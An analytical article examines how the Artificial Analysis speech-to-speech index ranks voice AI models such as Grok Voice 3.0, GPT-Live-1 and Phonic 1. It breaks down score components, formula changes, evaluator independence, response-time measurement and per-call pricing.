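| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 97.7 | 68.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 82.6 |

Grok Voice 3.0's index score of 86.9 is an average of four different kinds of success. Both xAI and Artificial Analysis have printed index scores with a percent sign, which is misleading because the score isn't the percentage of any one set of tasks that the model handled. A buyer can't use it to calculate how many customers' requests the model would complete.

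A model also needs all four results to appear in the index, and 22 models had them in mid-November. StepAudio 3 Realtime had the highest scores on the puzzles and on turn-taking at that time, but it was not ranked because it had no τ-Voice or Arena results.

### Where Grok's lead came from

Because the weights are equal, a four-point lead on one test is worth one point on the index. Grok's leads in October break down like this:

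| Source of the lead | Over GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | Over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Task success | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Preference | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| τ-Voice | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Total | +3.7 | +4.3 |

*Points on the index. Rounding means that the columns may not add up exactly.*

More than half of the lead over OpenAI comes from the logic puzzles, the part of the index least useful to a company with a support line.

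Grok would still lead without the puzzles, by 83.0 to GPT-Live-1's 80.9 on the average of the other three results. OpenAI scored higher only on τ-Voice, which would have to make up about two-thirds of the index for GPT-Live-1 to tie, with the remaining weight split equally among the other three results.

Most of the lead over Google, by contrast, comes from the Arena, where callers preferred Grok and it completed more of their tasks. The two models are almost equal on the puzzles. The Arena gap depends heavily on which Gemini model is compared, since the standard Gemini 3.8 Live did better there but scored only 74.5 on the index.

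Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a margin of error for the index, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each model's Elo has a margin of 28 points and that each had about 300 eligible task conversations, as older models did in September. The standard error is then about 0.6 points for Grok's index score and 0.9 for GPT-Live-1's, which is larger mainly because Artificial Analysis ran it through τ-Voice only once. The standard error of the gap is

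√(0.6² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.1 points.

A lead of 3.7 points is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. But if Artificial Analysis published the Arena results after only 100 calls per model, the minimum its rules allowed, the errors on launch day could have been almost twice as large, which would make the lead much less certain.

OpenAI may also be able to improve its score somewhat without a new voice model. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, and its changelog lists three higher settings for Astra as a standalone model. If GPT-Live-1 can use them, it might resolve more of the simulated calls, though with longer waits.

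### Why the rating is frozen

The formula uses the Elo a model had when it first qualified for publication, even if later votes change the model's rating. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain this rule, but the reason is probably stability, since votes about other models can also change a model's Elo.

On the November leaderboard, Grok Voice 3.0's live rating had slipped from 1070 to 1059 and GPT-Live-1's from 1048 to 1027, though neither model had changed. Using these live ratings would have lowered Grok's index score from 86.9 to 86.6 and GPT-Live-1's from 83.2 to 82.7, but the published scores stayed the same.

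Freezing can lock in an inaccurate rating because it fixes the rating when the model has the fewest votes. Artificial Analysis will publish a rating with a margin of up to 75 points either side. With that margin, a model rated 1070 could have an Arena Score anywhere from 75.4 to 87.9. Grok's index score could then be as low as 85.1 or as high as 88.2, and later votes wouldn't correct it.

The older models' "frozen" ratings also seem to have changed. According to Artificial Analysis, Grok Voice 2.0 had 908 points on the September board, which would give it an index score of about 78.3. Its published autumn score was 81.3, which implies a rating of around 1010, close to the 1011 in SpaceXSI's October table. The scores of other older models also fit their autumn ratings better than their September ones. Artificial Analysis probably recalculated the older ratings and froze them again.

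Setting the imaginary opponent's Elo at 800 also matters a little, because it shrinks the differences between the leading models, which are all well above 800. Each extra 100 Elo points adds less to the Arena Score than the last. Going from 800 to 900 adds 14 points, while going from 1000 to 1100 adds about 9. Grok's 22-point Elo lead over GPT-Live-1 becomes half a point on the index.

### Four versions since June

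Artificial Analysis has changed the recipe three times in under six months:

| Version | Period in 2026 | Components, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June to August | Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench, τ-Voice |
| 1.1 | August | The same three, plus Arena Score |
| 2.0 | August to December | Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, Arena Score, task success rate |
| 2.1 | From December | The same four, with τ-Voice 2.0 and recalculated Arena results |

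Version 1.1 can't have lasted long. The Arena opened on 24 August, and version 2.0 arrived before the end of the month.

These changes explain why Grok Voice 2.0 appears to have become worse. xAI announced it with a score of 82.9, and two months later SpaceXSI's table for version 3.0 gave it 81.3. The model's results on the tests it had already taken were the same. Under index version 1.0, the calculation was

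(97.2 + 95.1 + 56.5) / 3 ≈ 82.9.

The Arena then added a fourth result. A rating of 1011 gives an Arena Score of 77.1, which is below the average of the other three results, so it lowers the index by about 1.5 points. Replacing the turn-taking score of 95.1 with a task success rate of 94.6 lowers the index by another 0.1.

Other models' scores changed much more. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus would have scored 84.1 under version 1.0, ahead of Grok Voice 2.0, because it did extremely well on the puzzles and on turn-taking. Under version 2.0 it scored 69.5, because callers in the Arena disliked it and it failed more than a fifth of their tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High rose from 69.5 to 72.0, entirely because callers liked it. Its Arena Score was about 82, well above the average of its other results.

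The new formula reversed the order of the top two models in the original ranking. In June, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led Grok Voice 1.0 by 77.2 to 75.7. By mid-November, Grok Voice 1.0 led by 73.7 to 73.6.

It is therefore worth checking whether Grok Voice 3.0 was first in October only because of the August changes. Here are the four models from the launch announcement under each formula, using the same test results throughout:

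| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 86.5 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 86.1 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

The four models rank in the same order under all three formulas, with Grok Voice 3.0 first, so the August changes didn't put it in first place. Its lead over GPT-Live-1 is 3.7 points under version 2.0 and would have been about 2.5 under either of the older formulas. The lead is larger under version 2.0 because Grok is further ahead of OpenAI on task success than it was on turn-taking.

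### From GPT-Realtime-2 to Phonic 1

Models from four companies have led the index since June, and none has stayed in front for long. These are the dated leaders and their nearest listed rivals:

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Score | Next | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 77.2 | Grok Voice 1.0, 75.7 | 1.0 |
| By 5 August | Grok Voice 2.0 | 82.9 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High), 79.1 | 1.0 |
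| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 82.6 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra), 81.5 | 2.0 |
| 14 October | Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra), 83.2 | 2.0 |
| 29 October | Phonic 1 | 87.1 | Grok Voice 3.0, 86.9 | 2.0 |

When Artificial Analysis launched the index in June, OpenAI led because GPT-Realtime-2 was much better than Grok Voice 1.0 at turn-taking, though Grok was ahead on the other two tests. OpenAI's next version, GPT-Realtime-2.1, scored 79.1 and presumably led until Grok Voice 2.0 scored 82.9.

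The August entry is somewhat uncertain because xAI compared its model with only one OpenAI model and one Google model, and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus would have scored higher under the formula then in use. Artificial Analysis had Arena results for the Qwen model by 24 August, but it isn't clear whether it added the model to the index before the formula changed. After the change, the Qwen model could no longer have led. Based on the Arena ratings at the time, Grok Voice 2.0 would have scored about 78.4 under index version 2.0 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 about 74.0, so Grok would have stayed well ahead for the rest of the month.

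The next challenger was GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI made available to developers on 10 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* promoted the model's smooth handling of interruptions. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking five days later. Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reported that it took first place on its launch day, with GPT-Live-1 at 81.5.

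Google's score of 82.6 belongs to the Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live. The standard version scored eight points lower. In press reports, Blake's summary wrongly gives 82.6 to both versions, and Riley attributes it to "Gemini 3.8 Live" without naming the version.

GPT-Live-1 had risen to 83.2 by the time Grok Voice 3.0 came out, while Gemini's score hadn't changed. OpenAI may therefore have regained the lead for part of the month before Grok's release. For the index to rise 1.7 points, the four component scores must rise by a total of nearly seven. A new τ-Voice run with 19 more of the 278 calls resolved could account for that, as could a recalculated Arena rating combined with a higher task success rate. Blake reports only the overall index scores, so the cause is unclear.

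The table also makes progress look slower than it was, because the best score appears to fall from 82.9 in August to 82.6 in September. Under the June formula, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking would have scored 86.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 89.0. Grok Voice 3.0's score would then be almost 12 points higher than that of the first leader, GPT-Realtime-2, a gain made in under four months.

Nearly all of that gain, 10.6 of the 11.8 points, comes from τ-Voice, where GPT-Realtime-2 resolved 39.8% of the simulated support calls and Grok Voice 3.0 resolved 71.6%. The puzzles and turn-taking together added a little over one point because GPT-Realtime-2 already scored above 95% on both. So leading the index has mostly depended on resolving more support calls, although Grok's lead over OpenAI in October came from other tests.

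### Phonic 1's lead of 0.2 points

Phonic 1 overtook Grok Voice 3.0 on the index, 87.1 to 86.9, by resolving more of the simulated calls in τ-Voice. Its lead on that test adds 2.1 points to its margin, and its lead on the puzzles adds 0.1. Grok's higher scores on preference and task success reduce the margin by 1.3 and 0.6 points.

Under the same assumptions about votes and conversations as before, the standard error of this gap is almost 0.9 points. Two equally good models would differ by 0.2 points or more about four times in five. Phonic 1 was first on the published ranking from 29 October, but the index is not good evidence that it is the better model overall.

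The order even depends on the rating of the imaginary opponent in the Arena formula. If Artificial Analysis had set it at 1000 instead of 800, preference would count for more among the leading models, and Grok would score 81.2 on the index to Phonic 1's 80.7. Nothing is obviously wrong with 1000, which Artificial Analysis already assigns to GPT-Realtime-1.5 to anchor the scale.

Phonic 1 wouldn't have appeared in the earlier versions of the index because it had no score on Full Duplex Bench. To beat Grok, it would have needed more than 88.3% on that test under version 1.0 and more than 93.6% under version 1.1. The first score looks fairly easy to beat, since 18 of the other 21 models in the index in mid-November had done so.

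The index gives a point of preference the same weight as a point of task performance, which few businesses would do, so a company choosing between Grok Voice 3.0 and Phonic 1 would learn more from the separate results. If it cares mainly about solving the customer's problem, it could average only τ-Voice and task success, which would put Phonic 1 ahead of Grok by 86.1 to 83.2, with GPT-Live-1 at 81.0. If it thinks callers will hang up on an agent they dislike, Grok's higher preference rating is a reason to choose Grok instead.

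### The index in December

On 23 November, Artificial Analysis still ranked Phonic 1 first at 87.1, followed by Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 83.2. By then, the summary table no longer listed Grok Voice 1.0 or 2.0, so a company still using either version couldn't compare it with 3.0 there.

Those are the last scores dated to index version 2.0. In December, Artificial Analysis introduced version 2.1, which uses τ-Voice 2.0, the revised test with 150 tasks. It also recalculated all the Arena results, which changed the Arena Scores and task success rates. Only the Big Bench Audio results stayed the same.

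This means three-quarters of Grok Voice 3.0's score is new, and the 86.9 from its launch isn't comparable with any score under version 2.1. The old figures don't show who leads under the new version either. If Grok gained one point on Phonic 1 in τ-Voice and nothing else changed, it would be back in first place. Phonic has also released Phonic 1.1, which may be better than the model that overtook Grok.

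The smaller set of tasks will make narrow leads even harder to interpret. τ-Voice 2.0 results have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which alone adds more than half a point of uncertainty to the index score, over twice the gap between Phonic 1 and Grok in November.

Artificial Analysis still says that the index uses frozen Elo ratings, but in the December change it replaced the old ratings with results from the new calculation. A score is therefore stable only until the next revision, and anyone who quotes one should give the date and the version of the index.

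### How independent is the evaluator?

Riley describes Artificial Analysis as an independent testing firm, and its homepage, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, carries the heading "Independent analysis of AI". The description is fair in one important sense, because the firm has no voice model of its own in the ranking and runs the tests itself instead of collecting figures from the companies. It also publishes results that the companies would rather leave out, including the τ-Voice scores missing from SpaceXSI's comparison table.

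The Artificial Analysis homepage doesn't list the company's funders, so a buyer can't tell whether any of the ranked companies are also customers or investors. This isn't evidence of bias, but "independent" usually suggests that someone could check for such ties.

Artificial Analysis has public ties to some of the companies it ranks. In November it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark for work with complex visual files. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an alliance to develop tests of cyber defense, with NVIDIA, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI as launch partners. The partners supplied some of the tests in the resulting cyber defense index. Google competes for the top of the speech ranking, and NVIDIA has two models on the same leaderboard, though neither has a Speech to Speech Index score.

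Through these partnerships, Artificial Analysis works with companies whose products it judges. The partnerships concern other benchmarks. There is no sign that they have affected the speech results, where Google lost first place within a month.

The voice tests also use parts made by competitors. In τ-Voice, OpenAI's models write the simulated customers' lines, and ElevenLabs supplies the voices. ElevenLabs also sells speech-to-speech models that are evaluated on the same test, and a model could conceivably process speech more accurately when the voice comes from its own maker. Even if ElevenLabs has this advantage, its better model resolved 47.6% of the calls, far behind Grok.

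The companies almost certainly give Artificial Analysis early access to their models. SpaceXSI published Grok Voice 3.0's index score on the day of the release, and Google's new model also had a score on its launch day. To produce Grok Voice 3.0's score, Artificial Analysis needed at least 100 Arena calls with paid participants, 1,000 spoken puzzles and at least one full run of the 278 τ-Voice scenarios. It is unlikely to have arranged all this in a few hours.

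Early access gives buyers an outside test result at the same time as the company's own claims. But a company could submit several unreleased versions and launch whichever scored best. Nothing suggests that SpaceXSI did this. If five versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.6 points, the highest score would be about 0.7 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between Phonic 1 and Grok, but much less than Grok's lead over OpenAI. The methodology sets a minimum number of calls for publishing a rating but no limit on how many unreleased versions a company may submit.

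Outsiders can check only part of the index. The Big Bench Audio questions and Sierra's code for τ-Voice are public, so another laboratory could repeat those tests. Sierra and Artificial Analysis both ran τ-Voice on Grok Voice 1.0 and got results 15 points apart, which shows why a second test is useful. Outsiders can't repeat the Arena, which makes up half of the index, because Artificial Analysis keeps all but one of the scenarios private and doesn't release the participants' recordings or transcripts. There are good reasons for this, including the participants' privacy, but buyers have to trust Artificial Analysis's results for that half of the index.

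## Response time and how it is measured

In mid-November 2026, Grok Voice 3.0 took an average of 0.81 seconds to start answering a spoken question, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. It was faster than the OpenAI and Google models that SpaceXSI included in its launch comparison, but slower than Grok Voice 2.0 and several models from smaller companies. SpaceXSI calls the model's latency "class-leading". Customers on a real support call would usually wait longer than 0.81 seconds, because the test involves no phone line or lookups.

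### Why short silences matter

*Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) timed how quickly people replied to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The gap averaged about 0.2 seconds overall, with language averages ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. People can reply this fast because they start preparing an answer before the other person has finished.

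Speakers also tended to confirm something faster than they denied it, so a pause can suggest that the answer is no. A customer who asks whether the warranty covers the router and hears two seconds of silence may expect bad news. The customer might also say "hello?", which the agent could mistake for a new request.

Grok's average response time of 0.81 seconds is about four times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation. That may be fast enough for a support line, where callers are used to waiting while someone looks things up. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by two OpenAI engineers (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), describes a reply in under a second as what people expect from conversation.

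### Where the wait comes from

Suppose the customer with the dead router says, "My account number is 4492071. Is there an outage?" The wait for an answer has several parts.

The phone line and network add delay because the question has to reach SpaceXSI's servers and the reply has to travel back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a server 6,000 kilometers away adds at least 60 milliseconds to each exchange. When OpenAI tested GPT-Live on real traffic, Uberti and Malkani found that distant servers could add delay at several points, so the company moved the computing closer to users.

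A poor connection can add much more delay. Agora, which sells software for live audio and video, tested GPT-Live on a real phone soon after its launch. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) reports that packet loss, where some of the audio never arrives, added 314 milliseconds to GPT-Live's response time and 2.4 seconds to that of OpenAI's previous generation of voice models.

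By default, SpaceXSI's separate transcription service waits for 400 milliseconds of silence before deciding that the speaker has finished. A voice system that waits that long has already taken twice as long as a person typically takes to reply. In older systems, a small model called a turn detector decides when the speaker has finished, and the main model can't start until then. GPT-Live has no separate detector because its voice model listens continuously.

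A longer wait is sometimes better. OpenAI reports that the language-learning company Speak used GPT-Live-1 to give learners more time to think, which cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier systems.

The model needs time to compute the first sound of its reply, and more time if it reasons beforehand. In May, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds at minimal reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

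**Tool calls** add to the response time. The agent can't say whether there is an outage until the company's software has checked. With GPT-Live, the voice model also has to pass the request to its backend. OpenAI shortens this step by starting the backend at the beginning of the conversation and loading the context in advance. The voice model can talk while it waits, but Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that this can't hide an arbitrarily long delay.

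Playback adds a short delay because audio arrives in small pieces, and the receiving software normally holds a few in reserve so that a late one doesn't leave a gap. GPT-Live sends its audio over WebRTC, a standard for live calls. When pieces are late, WebRTC can stretch the speech slightly and then speed it up to make up the time.

### How Artificial Analysis times a reply

Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio, the average number of seconds a model takes to produce its first sound. It tests every model on the same spoken puzzles from Big Bench Audio. Time to first audio is only part of the wait on a support call.

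The puzzles need no tools and aren't sent over a phone line. Artificial Analysis also doesn't specify whether its measurement includes the time a service takes to detect that the speaker has finished. If it doesn't, a Grok caller might wait 0.4 seconds for the system to detect the silence, 0.81 seconds for the model and perhaps 0.2 seconds for the line and playback, or about 1.4 seconds in total. The freight study that timed GPT-Live from the listener's side found an even larger difference between the service's own timestamps and the times at which the listener heard the speech.

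An average can also hide occasional long waits. An agent that takes 0.7 seconds for 95% of its replies and 2.9 seconds for the rest averages 0.81 seconds. In a call with 20 replies, the customer would experience roughly one 2.9-second wait.

Each puzzle is also a separate conversation, while a support call can last half an hour. A call that long may exceed what the model can handle at once. Shortening the history takes time, and so does processing the shortened version. To avoid a pause, OpenAI prepares a second copy of GPT-Live with the shorter history while the first copy keeps talking.

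Heavy traffic can also slow a service down. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI ran it silently alongside its existing voice mode on a growing share of real conversations. One supporting component reached its limit earlier than OpenAI had expected from its load tests, and delays built up.

How quickly an agent stops talking when a customer interrupts also matters, but time to first audio does not measure it. Agora found that GPT-Live took 500 milliseconds longer to stop than OpenAI's older voice modes.

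Response times can also change after a model's release. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-Realtime-2 at 1.14 seconds with high reasoning effort, less than half the figure reported in May. OpenAI may have made the service faster, the model may now output a short phrase before it finishes reasoning, or the two figures may come from different tests.

### Is Grok's speed class-leading?

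These were the times to first audio in mid-November, with τ-Voice results to show how well each model handled simulated support calls:

| Model | Company | Time to first audio | Calls resolved in τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepslate Opal | Deepslate | 0.44 s | 17.5% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | ElevenLabs | 0.57 s | 47.6% |
| Phonic 1 | Phonic | 0.61 s | 79.9% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | SpaceXSI | 0.70 s | 56.5% |
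| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXSI | 0.81 s | 71.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | OpenAI | 0.81 s | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Google | 1.18 s | 30.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | OpenAI | 1.24 s | 59.3% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | SpaceXSI | 1.25 s | 52.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 1.34 s | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Google | 1.35 s | 68.6% |

The "under one second" part of SpaceXSI's claim is accurate on this measure, though response times that short are not unusual. Of the 40 models with a published time, 17 took less than a second. Nine were faster than Grok Voice 3.0, and two tied with it.

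Whether Grok leads its class on response time depends on which models it is compared with. It started speaking about half a second sooner than the two rivals in the launch table, GPT-Live-1 with Astra and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. The comparison is reasonable because all three resolved a similar share of support calls. Deepslate Opal starts quickly, but that is little use to a business if it resolves fewer than one call in five.

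Phonic 1 is harder to exclude because it was faster than Grok and resolved more of the calls. It took first place on the index two weeks after SpaceXSI made its claim, so "class-leading" may have been fair on launch day if it meant the fastest of the most capable models, but the claim was out of date by the end of October.

Phonic also exaggerates how slow its competitors are. According to Phonic's *The speech-to-speech model company*, its agent responds in 600 milliseconds while others take a second or more. The Artificial Analysis result supports the 600-millisecond figure, but ElevenLabs' model was slightly faster than Phonic's, and both newer versions of Grok took less than a second.

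OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 matched Grok's response time, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog was faster, at 0.63 seconds. A company that handles simple calls might do well enough with a less capable model that answers just as quickly.

In December 2025, xAI advertised an average time to first audio of less than one second for its voice agents and described them as nearly five times faster than the closest competitor. Grok Voice 1.0, released in April 2026, took more than one second in the November figures. Version 2.0 cut the time to 0.70 seconds, and version 3.0 raised it to 0.81 seconds.

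That makes the new model about 16% slower to start responding than the one it replaced. Few customers would notice an extra tenth of a second, and the delay seems well worth a 15-percentage-point increase in the share of simulated calls resolved. But a company that upgrades from version 2.0 because of the "class-leading latency" shouldn't expect faster replies.

### The 40% claim

SpaceXSI also says that Grok Voice 3.0 has 40% less delay than GPT-Live-1. Riley describes this as producing the first audio about 40% faster on τ-Voice, which simulates support calls. 杨 also cites the reduction alongside the τ-Voice score as evidence of a better balance between intelligence and speed.

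The figure probably comes from the spoken puzzles instead. The times on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard give

(1.34 − 0.81) / 1.34 ≈ 0.396,

or almost exactly 40%. Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on Big Bench Audio, and its methodology describes no separate timing for τ-Voice. SpaceXSI may have combined each model's τ-Voice score with its response time on the puzzles, which would explain why both reports mention them together.

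The arithmetic is correct, but Grok may not answer customers 40% sooner on support calls, because neither model has to look up an account or follow a long policy in the puzzle test. The difference on a call could be larger or smaller, depending on how quickly each system uses its tools.

If the half-second advantage carried over, a call with 20 replies would have about 11 seconds less silence. A customer might notice that, but one slow database lookup could easily cancel out the difference.

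### The first sound and the answer

A voice agent can start speaking quickly before it has anything useful to say. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, can begin with "let me check that" while it reasons, or say "looking that up now" during a tool call. Time to first audio would measure only the delay before the agent's first word, not how long a customer waits to learn, for example, whether there is an outage.

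The earlier formula for silences during a lookup can also show when the answer begins. As before, *s* is the length of the agent's first sentence, *r* the time before it sends the tool call and *t* the time the tool takes. If the agent starts that sentence *f* seconds after the customer stops talking, the answer begins after

*f* + max(*s*, *r* + *t*) seconds.

With Grok's average of 0.81 seconds, a two-second filler sentence and a tool call sent half a second into it, a one-second lookup means that the answer begins after 2.81 seconds. Here is how that compares with an agent that sends the same request at the same moment but stays silent until it has the result:

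| Agent | Lookup | First sound | Answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a filler sentence | 1 s | 0.81 s | 2.81 s |
| Stays silent | 1 s | 2.31 s | 2.31 s |
| Uses a filler sentence | 4 s | 0.81 s | 5.31 s |
| Stays silent | 4 s | 5.31 s | 5.31 s |

*Calculated examples, not measurements.*

With the short lookup, the silent agent gives the answer half a second sooner, even though its time to first audio is almost three times as long. With the long lookup, both agents answer at the same time, and most people would probably prefer the one that told them it was checking.

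Some leaderboard results suggest that newer models separate speaking from thinking in this way. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.96 seconds to start speaking on its minimal setting and 2.99 seconds on its high one. The Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live, however, started only 0.17 seconds later than the standard version. Replacing GPT-Live-1's Sol backend with the more powerful Astra added just 0.1 seconds. The extra reasoning may still have delayed the answers themselves, but the leaderboard doesn't show when they began.

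Phonic says its early tool calls remove the need to say "let me check on that". General-purpose frontier models, which the company calls "supervisor agents", help the voice model with these calls.

In Phonic's own demonstration, its agent took 1.1 seconds to answer after tool calls, while GPT-Live took 15.7 seconds, about 14 times as long. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-Live-1 with Astra took only about twice as long as Phonic 1 to produce its first sound. The larger gap is plausible when one system can finish its lookups before the customer stops talking and the other has to hand them to a backend. But a vendor's demonstration of its own product is much weaker evidence than an independent average over many calls, and GPT-Live's result would also depend on its backend and reasoning effort.

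Phonic loses its head start if the customer gives the account number only after describing the problem, because the lookup can't begin without it. A company comparing Phonic with Grok should time some calls where the number comes first and others where it comes last, measuring from the customer's last word to the first word of the actual answer.

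## Price per minute and cost per call

Grok Voice 3.0 costs $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour. This is the same as version 2.0 but 60% more than version 1.0, which cost $0.05 a minute. Companies using the "grok-voice-latest" alias began paying the higher rate when the alias switched to 2.0 on 5 August. xAI had announced the date and let customers stay on 1.0 at the old price (Kharisma, 2026, *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing*).

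At $0.08 a minute, a five-minute call about a dead router costs 40 cents before any extras.

### What the company pays for

According to xAI's price page, SpaceXSI charges for the whole session by default, so silence costs as much as speech. If the customer spends a minute looking for the router, the company pays 8 cents for that minute. A cheaper option for push-to-talk systems charges only for audio sent and received, but it doesn't suit phone calls because callers have no button to hold down while they speak.

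Some things cost extra:

| Item | Charge |
|---|---|
| Phone number from SpaceXSI | $0.01 a minute |
| Text message sent to the model | $0.004 each |
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 searches |
| Search of the company's stored documents | $2.50 per 1,000 searches |

*The phone and search charges are from Kharisma's list of August 2026.*

The text charge doesn't apply to tool results, so an agent can look up many accounts without adding to that charge. Kharisma's list also has no charge for functions that run in the company's own software. But xAI's *Voice Agent API*, an older price page, listed function calling among the tools that could cost extra, so a buyer should check the first invoice for this charge.

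Kharisma, who writes for a company that sells AI support software, calculated that a six-minute call with two web searches, one document search and three text messages would cost about 56 cents. The audio alone would cost 48 cents, and most of the difference comes from the phone number.

### Minutes and tokens

OpenAI also charges by time for GPT-Live-1, at $0.05 a minute. According to its cost guide, the billed time includes silence and the time the backend spends working. OpenAI charges separately for the backend's work, based on the model and how much text it reads and writes.

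GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's older type of voice model, has no charge per minute. OpenAI bills it by the token, and counts one token for every 100 milliseconds of the customer's speech and one for every 50 milliseconds of the agent's. OpenAI charges $32 per million tokens for audio going in and $64 per million for audio coming out. A minute of each therefore costs:

- Customer speaking: 600 × $32 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.9 cents
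- Agent speaking: 1,200 × $64 / 1,000,000 ≈ 7.7 cents

A minute of the agent's speech therefore costs four times as much as a minute of the customer's. Silence is free because the service normally filters out empty audio before the model receives it. Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live are similarly uneven, at 0.5 cents per minute of audio in and 1.8 cents per minute out.

Long calls are where token billing gets complicated. The model receives the entire conversation again each time it replies, so the company pays for the customer's first sentence many times over. If each exchange adds *a* tokens and the call has *n* exchanges, the repeated audio comes to

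*a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens.

Suppose that the router call has 20 exchanges, and that the customer and the agent each speak for six seconds in every one. Each exchange adds 180 tokens, so the model receives 34,200 tokens of repeated audio. OpenAI reduces the price of repeated audio to $0.40 per million tokens when it can reuse earlier work, which it calls caching, but it doesn't guarantee this. Here is the audio bill with and without caching:

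| Call | New speech | Repeats, all cached | Repeats, none cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 exchanges, about 5 minutes | $0.19 | $0.01 | $1.09 |
| 40 exchanges, about 10 minutes | $0.38 | $0.06 | $4.49 |

*Calculated from OpenAI's prices, without the cost of instructions, reasoning or tools.*

Doubling the length of a call roughly quadruples the cost of repeated input, though good caching makes this increase hardly matter. The five-minute call costs about 21 cents with good caching, half the price of the same call on Grok, and $1.29 without caching. Changing the agent's instructions partway through a call makes caching less effective, so a developer could raise the bill considerably without noticing.

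The three bills respond differently when a call gets longer:

| What happens | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute of silence | +8 cents | +5 cents | No charge |
| The customer talks for another minute | +8 cents | +5 cents | +1.9 cents, plus repeats |
| The agent talks for another minute | +8 cents | +5 cents | +7.7 cents, plus repeats |

*Backend work on GPT-Live-1 is extra.*

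Grok's bill is the easiest to predict because a company can work out most of next month's cost from the number of minutes its customers spend on the phone.

### How Artificial Analysis compares costs

Because companies bill in such different ways, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same 40 questions from Big Bench Audio, the set of spoken logic puzzles. It then divides the total cost by the length of the questions and expresses the result per hour of input audio. These were the results in mid-November 2026, next to each model's score on the simulated support calls of τ-Voice:

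| Model | Cost per hour of input audio | Calls resolved in τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | $10.75 | 45.7% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | $5.83 | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $4.80 | 71.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | $4.47 | 59.3% |
| Phonic 1 | $4.20 | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | $3.50 | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 | 30.1% |

An hour of input audio includes only the questions, while an hour on the phone also includes the answers. If a model's maker charges for output, longer answers raise the cost per hour of questions.

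This probably explains the high figure for GPT-Realtime-2.1. At OpenAI's prices, an hour of questions costs $1.15 to send. The other $9.60 would pay for about two hours of speech from the model, though some of it may have paid for reasoning or instructions. The version with minimal reasoning cost more, at $11.31, so long spoken answers are a more likely cause than long reasoning. An agent that explains every step of a logic puzzle may give much shorter answers when it books a technician.

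Grok's figure exactly matches its list price for an hour, which is odd because SpaceXSI charges for the whole session, including the time Grok spends answering. Kharisma takes this as a sign that SpaceXSI doesn't charge separately for each side of the conversation. But the match also suggests that Artificial Analysis multiplied the list price by the length of the questions and left out the answers. If so, those 40 questions cost more than the leaderboard shows.

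### "Costs less than other frontier models"

SpaceXSI says that Grok Voice 3.0 "costs less than other frontier models". According to 杨, the company supported this with Artificial Analysis's figures for two OpenAI models. Riley gives the costs per task as about 2.5 cents for Grok, 3 cents for GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents for GPT-Realtime-2.1. These are the hourly costs restated for a question of about 19 seconds, a length that fits all three figures.

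The claim is correct for those two models on this measure, but it leaves out Google. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking cost 27% less than Grok, or about 1.8 cents for the same question. SpaceXSI listed it in its launch table as one of Grok's main competitors, so it's hard to argue that it isn't a frontier model. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live cost less than half a cent. Phonic 1 was also cheaper than Grok, as was GPT-Live-1 when it used Sol as its backend.

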